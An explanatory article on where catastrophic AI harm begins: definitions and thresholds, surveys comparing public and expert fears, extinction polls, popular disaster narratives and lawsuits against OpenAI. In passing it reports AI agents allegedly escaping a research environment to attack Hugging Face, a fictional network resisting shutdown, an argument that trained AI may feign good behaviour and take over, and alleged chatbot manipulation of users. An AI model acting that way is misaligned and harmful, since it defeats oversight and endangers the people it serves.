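# Where the public and specialists say catastrophic harm from AI begins

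## What does it mean to call a harm from AI catastrophic?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales, from a fraud against one person to, on some accounts, the extinction of humanity. Legislators, researchers and AI companies reserve the word "catastrophic" for the upper part of that range, but they disagree widely about where it begins. *California SB 53* (2025), which applies to developers of the largest models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks on a five-level scale, where "catastrophic" meant, among other things, more than one million deaths.

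In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed participants about AI harms on two very different scales for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Participants estimated the chance of a "harm event", in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and of a "catastrophe", in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of everyone alive (roughly 800 million people) within five years. The median expert forecast for 2050 was 62% for a harm event. For a catastrophe, it was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A headline writer could present any of these figures as the chance of an AI catastrophe, though the largest is at least twelve times the others and all three came from the same panel.

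### Four questions in one word

Some of the gap is disagreement about numbers. But people also use the word "catastrophic" without separating four questions about an event: how badly it hurts each person it reaches, how many people it reaches, how likely it is, and whether anyone can undo it. These questions can have different answers for the same event.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), measured the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly each would suffer) and its probability. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) plotted scope against intensity on a chart. A stolen car and a fatal crash both have personal scope, but the theft is endurable and the crash is terminal. A recession and a genocide in the same country can differ in the same way.

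A death toll combines scope and intensity in a single number, but it leaves out everyone who was harmed and survived. If a faulty AI system cut ten million households off from welfare payments for a year and nobody died, the toll would be zero despite the enormous scope. Anyone who wants to count such an event as catastrophic needs a second measure, such as money lost or damage to institutions.

Whether a harm is catastrophic doesn't depend on how probable it is, although the phrase "catastrophic risk" tends to hide this. Risk ordinarily means probability multiplied by magnitude, but *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability". On that usage, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is a catastrophic risk, but the near-certain loss of a few thousand jobs is not.

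Then there is recovery. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could bring civilisation down, severe disruption does not amount to permanent loss if humanity, enough of its civilisation and meaningful human agency survive or can recover. The analysis keeps apart the chance that a catastrophe happens, P(C), and the chance that a permanent end, E, follows once it has happened, P(E | C). The total chance of a permanent end is then

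P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C),

where the last term covers permanent losses that arrive with no preceding disaster.

The separation matters because the two chances can move in opposite directions. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and one in ten catastrophes is unrecoverable. The chance of a recoverable catastrophe is then 9%, and the chance of an unrecoverable one is 1%. A new safeguard cuts these to 4% and 0.9%. Both kinds are now less likely, but P(E | C), the chance that a catastrophe is unrecoverable, has risen from 10% to about 18% because the safeguard mostly prevented recoverable ones. Someone who looked only at P(E | C) would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

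Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a definition that does without death tolls. They model an AI system acting in an environment, and a designer who has preferences about how that environment develops. Two reference values mark out the scale:

- **Baseline value** is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the system. Below it, the system does harm.
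- **Orthogonal value** is what the designer can expect from a course of events that bears no relation to human preferences. It is usually far lower, because the actual world contains a great deal that suits people: the results of their past work, and conditions such as breathable air to which they have adapted.

How catastrophic an outcome is depends on how far it has fallen from baseline towards orthogonal value, meaning how much of the benefit of past human activity the system has undone. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its designer only slightly below baseline, which is bad but not catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues reject the worst possible outcome as the lower reference point because it would represent a malicious machine, and the usual worry is about an indifferent one. Clearing a rainforest is a disaster for its animals, but it would be worse for them if people set out to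 torture them.

This definition can hide a small chance of ruin. Performance in this model is an expected value, an average over everything the designer is unsure of. A system with a 99% chance of large benefits and a 1% chance of ruin could therefore average out above baseline, and its performance would not count as catastrophic. Many people who worry about AI have this kind of gamble in mind, and they need the probability of ruin to be stated separately.

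### Global and existential catastrophe

Much of the vocabulary comes from an older literature on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded that "global catastrophic risk" had no sharp definition and used it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They counted an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escaped unharmed, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake. They left the range between those thresholds vague and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Many past events count as global catastrophes by the higher standard, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

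Readers soon made this definition more precise. Baum reported it as "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more", which makes the upper point the threshold and omits the vague range below it.

The recent AI definitions are scattered around these figures. California's 50 casualties are one two-hundredth of the death toll that the 2008 book dismissed as too small. The million deaths on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used fall within the book's vague range, and the 800 million in the forecasting survey are 80 times its upper end. Part of the difference is in scope, since Bostrom and Cirkovic were defining a *global* catastrophe and California's legislators left out that word. A state that regulates companies has no obvious reason to ask them for precautions only against worldwide damage. But a probability or policy argument based on one definition may not hold under the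 other.

Bostrom and Cirkovic treated existential risks as the subset of global catastrophic risks that threaten to extinguish intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. On their chart, these risks are terminal in intensity and affect every generation that could come to exist. Because nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe and learn from it, they concluded that all prevention has to happen in advance. They added that how much worse such a catastrophe would be than one that humanity survives depends on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future.

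The US Congress borrowed both terms but narrowed the meaning of "existential risk". The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the federal government to assess both kinds of risk, and RAND (2024) carried out an assessment under it. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at a global scale, and an existential risk as only "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove could be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom even if nobody died, but it could not be one under the Act, because people would still exist.

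### Harm, probability, capability and computing power

Definitions of catastrophe describe outcomes, but developers and regulators have to act before an outcome occurs. They use several kinds of threshold, and a hypothetical case shows how these differ. Suppose a company has trained a model that can help someone with little scientific training make a dangerous pathogen, and that an outbreak would kill about 3,000 people.

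A **severity threshold** is the minimum amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. The outbreak would exceed California's threshold sixty times over but fall far short of a threshold of a million deaths, so whether it is "catastrophic" depends on which threshold one uses. Neither threshold measures how likely the outbreak is.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term **risk threshold** for a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity. Another common name is **risk tolerance**. Suppose a company will accept at most an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an outbreak of a certain size, and its analysts estimate that releasing a model would add 2 in 10,000. The company must then add safeguards or keep the model back. US aviation sets a similar limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a safe landing. Aircraft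 engineers have decades of flight records to work from, but nobody has a comparable record of chatbots and pathogens, and Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to settle decisions.

So companies mostly test what the model can do. In the invented case, a **capability threshold** might be that volunteers without laboratory experience can complete every step of a harmless stand-in procedure when working with the model. Stricter safeguards would apply once the model crossed that threshold. This test is feasible, but its result is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to start an outbreak, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. If every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders, the model could cross the threshold while the chance of an outbreak stayed small. Koessler and colleagues observed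 in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and rarely asked how likely it was to do so.

A **compute threshold**, which counts the arithmetic operations used in training, is cruder still. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the company plans to use twice that, the rule covers the model before anyone knows whether it has learned any biology. If a rival uses better data to reach the same skill with half of 10^26 operations, its model is just as dangerous but the rule doesn't cover it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation and new architectures as ways to raise capability without more computing power, and recommends using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Koessler and colleagues agree. They advise first deciding how much risk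 is acceptable, then tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and using that to work out the capability at which the risk would become too great.

One California statute combines thresholds for compute, capability, severity and probability. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds, and sets the severity line at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. It gives no number for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so two developers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether a risk of 2 in 10,000 is material.

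### Who counts as the public, and who as a specialist

In research on attitudes to AI, "the public" means people without professional expertise in AI. Researchers usually measure their views with representative surveys. "Specialists" are a much more varied group: AI researchers, risk analysts, safety staff at AI developers, people who draft legislation, and trained forecasters, including "superforecasters", whose past predictions were unusually accurate.

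The term "AI researcher" can also be defined broadly. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified researchers through recent papers in four branches of computer science, which brought in scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. They emailed 99,516 people in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from universities and research organisations. They object to surveys that treat researchers as oracles and ask them for the probability of extinction, because a single median hides how much researchers differ. Views did differ in an earlier survey they describe of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, 21% were simply positive and about 10% were sceptical.

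Experts divide most sharply when safety researchers are counted separately. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Field describes two views behind the answers, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent. The safety group had about ten people at most, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is unreliable. The camps also overlap. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both opinions.

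The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), on the launch of its expert panel, reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is compatible with Field's survey, in which academics and industry staff also gave similar answers. The institute's four categories do not separate out safety researchers. It also asked mainly for predictions about AI progress, and people who expect the same progress can still disagree about whether its dangers are exaggerated.

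## Which harms do the public and specialists fear most?

When people answer in their own words, both the public and specialists mostly name harms that already happen, such as false information, scams and careless use of AI. Few mention human extinction. But when pollsters ask about it, many people say it concerns them, including 73% of Americans in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of the difference comes from how the question is asked.

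### Similar fears, different hopes

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London took some questions for their 2024 survey of AI researchers from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Respondents to both chose from a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social interaction. Worse customer service is not a catastrophe, but it ranked this high because respondents chose the harms they expected, including mild ones.

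The two groups differed far more over benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public saw no positive impact. So a researcher and a member of the public who both worry about disinformation may still disagree about whether AI is worth having. Similarly, in the earlier survey of AI scientists that the team describes, scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits.

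It is hard to know how well the researchers' answers represent their field. The team collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 from an online archive and emailed about 100,000 of their 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, with two reminders and no payment. The team gives the response rate as 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those emailed, finished it, and the final analysis includes 4,260, or 4.3%. A large sample does little to correct for differences between people who reply and those who don't, and the team assumes that some of this self-selection took place.

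The comparison with the public has weaknesses too. The researchers reported working in 92 countries, and they answered up to a year after the British public did. The team checked and found that the answers of researchers in the UK did not differ substantially, which addresses the difference in country but not the difference in timing.

In the United States, the public and AI experts are similarly worried about some harms but differ widely over others. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts. Similar shares were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and about bias (55% of each). But 56% of the public and 25% of experts were that concerned about job losses, as were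 57% of the public and 37% of experts about the loss of human connection. As in Britain, the experts were much more hopeful, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The share of US adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The expert figures date from 2024, so the gap between the public and experts on jobs may have changed.

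### What people name first

O'Donovan's team also asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each to up to three. Malicious use was the largest category at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth at 3.4%, or about 126 people, behind bias, privacy and hype. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention the AI safety field gives to extreme and speculative risks.

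The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers. Karanam, the team member who did most of the coding, has written that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. The coders had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories. Fear of powerful AI might then outrank malicious use as a single category, but not if related categories are merged on that side too, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

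The categories also don't separate catastrophic harms from lesser ones. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen would have been counted under malicious use, as would one who feared fake invoices. Few respondents described particular cases of misuse, as Karanam notes, so we can't tell how many of them had mass deaths in mind. The 3.4% includes only those who named extinction, rogue AI or something close to it, so the share whose greatest worry is a catastrophe of any kind could be much higher.

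Researchers' fears also vary with whether they think artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though the questionnaire didn't define it. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that it is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk (5% against 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

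In their own words, people mostly describe everyday harms too. In June 2025, 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI to society as high, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Pew also asked people to explain their ratings. The main reasons given by those who saw high risks, as summarised by the website New Space Economy (2025), were the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), the accuracy of information (18%), loss of human control (17%), malicious use (11%) and jobs (9%). Jobs come last of these five, although in a Pew survey a year earlier, which asked about jobs by name, more than half of US adults said they were extremely or very concerned about job losses.

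The 17% who mentioned loss of control amount to about one in ten US adults. That is more than the 4.0% of researchers in the "alignment and control" category, though the two sets of coders may have defined their categories differently. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

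### Ratings from a list

When people rate each harm separately, they don't have to choose just one. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports an October 2025 study in which the website Clearer Thinking showed 403 Americans 16 concerns in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every kind of thinking, came thirteenth. It still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other concern except the possible suffering of AI systems.

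The scores are more informative than the ranks here because, below the top three, many averages were too close to tell apart with a sample of this size. People who rated one concern highly also tended to rate the others highly, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. A high rating for superintelligence may therefore partly reflect unease about AI in general.

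The study also tested whether frightening detail affected scores. Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence ended by raising the possibility that all life on Earth could die out. Averaged over all the concerns, the longer descriptions raised scores by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

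Leaving a harm off a survey's list can matter more. Clearer Thinking's list had no environmental item. In the same month, Roy Morgan asked Australians to explain their views of AI in their own words for *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Among the reasons for thinking that AI creates more problems than it solves, environmental damage came third, at 18%. Pew's comparison of experts and the public reports no question about extinction, so it can't show whether the two groups differ over that as they do over jobs.

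Ipsos did include extinction in an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that inequality would grow. Extinction came last of the five, with 33% calling the risk high.

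### Asking about extinction directly

Other pollsters have asked about extinction without setting it beside other harms. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. Their results, with the others so far, run from 25% to 73%:

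| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, September 2026, as reported by The Blaze | How great a risk there is of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Ipsos, October 2026, as reported by The Pulse of NH | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |
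| The Argument, May and June 2026 | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Roy Morgan, Australia, October 2025 | Whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades" | 25% yes |

Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with. It asks how concerned people are about something that "could potentially" happen, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently answer "very concerned." Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is fair as long as "a risk" can be very small.

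In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, the basis for The Express Tribune's headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Without the "moderate" group, the figure falls to 37%. That is close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high, and not far from the 27% of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely. So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans agree when the claim is strong, which is far fewer than 73% but still tens of millions of people.

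Roy Morgan's respondents could say only yes or no, so some of the 75% who said no may have been unsure. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer on AI, and that on some questions about a fifth of people choose it. Roy Morgan's question also has a time limit, which the American questions don't appear to have. Its most useful result is the trend, with 25% of Australians saying yes, up from 20% when the company asked about the same risk in 2023.

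The timing of the polls may have raised the American figures. Politico conducted its poll as current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone, and Quinnipiac published its poll at the end of the same month.

Roser uses five surveys of Americans' general attitude to AI to show how much the choice of answers affects the results. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 42% called AI good for society while 57% called it bad. The questions differ in other ways, but many people with mixed feelings seem to choose the positive answer when there is no middle one. All five surveys had more negative than positive answers. None of the five questions covered which harms people had in mind, so the results can't show whether the negative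 views come from concerns about extinction or about customer service.

Roser also left out every poll that let people sign themselves up. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random, 3% agreed. Careless or joking respondents most inflate the figures for rare and extreme opinions, and near-certainty that AI will destroy humanity may be one of those opinions. Ipsos recruits its panel at random, so its figures on this point deserve more trust than those from volunteer samples such as Clearer Thinking's.

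### Possible, but not first

Polling from The Argument gives the clearest evidence that people can take extinction seriously without ranking it first. While 27% of voters said that extinction from AI was likely, only 6% listed AI among their two most important political issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) didn't list AI. The words "Don't care" in the title go too far, because voters could list only two issues and can care about more. Some people may also answer "likely" in a poll without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

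In a Roy Morgan survey, a quarter of respondents said that AI presents a risk of extinction, but extinction was not among the five most common reasons people gave for thinking AI creates more problems than it solves. The most common reason was the loss of critical thinking and creativity, at 20%.

The same person could answer four polls truthfully and be counted differently in each. For example, a woman might think that AI scams are almost certain to reach her elderly parents and that there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. If asked an open question about her greatest worry, she would probably say "scams". If given a list, she might rate both as very concerning. She would tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned about human survival and The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

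Surveys of specialists have the same problem, and it is the main weakness in how O'Donovan and colleagues use their 3%. They object to treating researchers as oracles, and mainly criticise a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that asked for the probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They add that the survey's framing left no room for people who see the risks of AI differently, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their approach draws on earlier sociological work, which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. Asking for a number can hide that uncertainty.

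It's true that skill at building AI systems doesn't make anyone a good forecaster, and that a question about extinction alone can't show whether a respondent cares more about bias. The complaint about diversity is weaker, because a survey of probabilities can show how far researchers disagree if it publishes the full spread of answers and not just the median.

But asking people for their greatest worry doesn't measure how serious they think other harms are. Suppose ten researchers each put the chance of extinction at 10%, and another ten put it at zero. If all twenty worry most about misinformation, the share naming existential risk is 0% in both groups, though most people would find the first group's estimate alarming. In Field's small survey of AI experts, more than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is compatible with 3%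 naming existential risk first. Measuring how severe specialists think each harm would be requires asking about each one separately, as Saeri and colleagues did.

O'Donovan's team concludes that policymakers and researchers should work together on risks already of clear concern, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their results are good evidence that researchers have many worries besides extinction and that the public shares several of them. To justify setting extreme risks aside, they would also need to show that researchers consider those risks negligible, which they can't do by asking for a person's single greatest worry.

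## What do popular accounts of AI disaster describe?

A survey answer such as "jobs" or "loss of control" names a fear without describing the events behind it. Film-makers, authors, journalists and lawyers do describe events, and they differ over whom AI will hurt and when the harm begins. Five accounts recur:

| Account | Harm | Victim | When the harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takeover in film and news | Conquest or killing by machines | Humanity, or the few people nearby | When machines escape control or turn on people |
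| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Extinction | Everyone | When someone builds a superintelligence, though the deaths come later |
| Mass job loss | Lost income, status and purpose | Workers and people about to start work | When AI replaces a worker, or when the worker starts to expect it |
| Collapse of shared truth | Nobody can tell real recordings from fakes | The public as a whole | No identifiable moment |
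| Death or breakdown after chatbot use | Suicide, psychosis or violence | One user, or someone close to them | Somewhere in weeks or months of conversation |

### Takeover in film, news and print

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network starts a nuclear war that kills billions after its operators try to shut it down. In *Ex Machina*, a robot kills its maker and escapes. The scale differs, but in both stories the audience can see when the machine turns on people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such films help people picture a loss of control but make it look like a problem for superheroes instead of policymakers.

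Specialists complained about these stories before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Most interviewees for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought the dominant stories drew more on science fiction than on the state of the technology. Hollywood also has plots other than takeover. One interviewee named the Pinocchio story as one of two main ones, citing the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*.

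By 2026, journalists were reporting real escapes by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to California's attorney general, hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's research environment and kept up the attack for more than two days. A film about an AI takeover could begin with a similar escape, but the attorney general's complaint concerns break-ins to computer systems and databases, which he could sue over without anyone having died.

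In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent AI would take over and kill everyone, even if it didn't hate people the way a film villain does. Developers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives developers very little control over what the system ends up aiming at, and that it might behave well in training for reasons unrelated to human welfare. Once it became far more capable than people, they argue, it would pursue its own aims and use up what people need to live, leaving no survivors to learn from the first failure.

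The two authors put the decisive moment at when someone builds the system, which could be before it has hurt anybody. A government that waited for a smaller disaster as a warning might not get one.

These accounts rely heavily on the claim that training gives developers little control over a system's aims. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, objected on stage to Soares that language models may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting human goals because they learn from human writing (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). That would help if a system misunderstood its instructions. But a system can understand people's goals without sharing them, so the objection also needs evidence that models acquire human values from human writing.

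### Harms that a death toll would miss

One popular account of AI disaster is mass job loss, which need not involve any deaths. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, and 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put "too many people" out of work. Respondents decided for themselves how many was too many, so the poll doesn't establish a severity threshold.

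This worry came before any general rise in unemployment, and the US rate was 4.2% when the team was writing. People in its focus groups often talked about respect and being replaceable. For them, the harm may begin when an employer first treats them as replaceable, even if they keep their jobs. The team also cites a German study covering 2000 to 2020 that found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being or mental health. This is somewhat reassuring about older forms of AI, but the study period ended before chatbots were doing office work.

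In the account of collapsing truth, the harm is even harder to date. A deepfake is a realistic recording or image, made with AI, of something that never happened. A fake sex video hurts an identifiable person as soon as it circulates. The wider fear is that, after enough fakes, people will no longer be able to settle arguments with recordings. Voters would believe invented scandals, and politicians could dismiss real ones as fake. No single fake would cause this, so the harm has no clear starting date or identifiable set of victims. Some specialists describe a loss of human influence that is just as gradual. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos. That worry is close to this fear, but it would also cover a single forged video on the eve of an election.

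### One person and a chatbot

In the last account, the harm can have a single victim. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. More families and users have sued since. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) covers a suit on behalf of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His lawyers allege that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. If these allegations are true, the harm began long before the death or breakdown that led to each lawsuit.

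Individual deaths seem to catch the public's attention more than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked with the news coverage of particular deaths, including Raine's, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until they rose with the suicide stories of August 2025. People search for whatever is in the news, so these figures reflect coverage as well as concern.

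State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have treated even a small number of such deaths as intolerable. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and more testing. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, their letter referred to at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so," in response to a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls that opens the document.

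Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states' examples include helping with violence or suicide, or failing to discourage it, encouraging delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

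A complaint can cover both suicide and tax advice because its legal basis is deception. The states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading customers about safety, and that it created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health. Neither claim requires a minimum number of deaths or injuries, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law on large AI models. Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He cited incidents across the country and his office's concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection.

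The attorneys general are just as willing to warn about the largest harms. Idaho's complaint, as quoted in Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, lists the "irreparable harm" to the public as "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Montana's complaint cites warnings by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that getting AI wrong might mean human extinction, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. A child's death is irreparable, and the end of a civilisation may be too, but the second would affect far more people. Idaho's lawyers did not need to decide where between the two a catastrophe begins.

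OpenAI disputes that it has neglected safety. Responding to the October suits, a spokesperson said that the company had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average. The week before, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had said that some of the protections in the teenage version don't work as intended.

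The 15-minute average doesn't resolve the states' main worry, because a few vulnerable teenagers could still be talking to the chatbot for hours. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, is more direct. The company argues that, to the extent that anything can be called a cause, Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

Causation is hard to prove in all these cases. A product with so many users will have some who die by suicide whatever it tells them, so a list of deaths can't show how many the chatbot caused. The families rely instead on what the chatbot wrote. The Raines have produced chat logs in which, they say, it validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts. A court could find the logs persuasive in his case, but they wouldn't show how common such harm is among all users.

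### What reading about extinction does

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms like these. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts that a *Washington Post* article a week later quoted critics who accused believers in an AI apocalypse of obsessing over one catastrophe and ignoring many others.

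Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing as a control group. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

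Headlines about extinction made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study, in February 2024, and 0.25 in the third, that June, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

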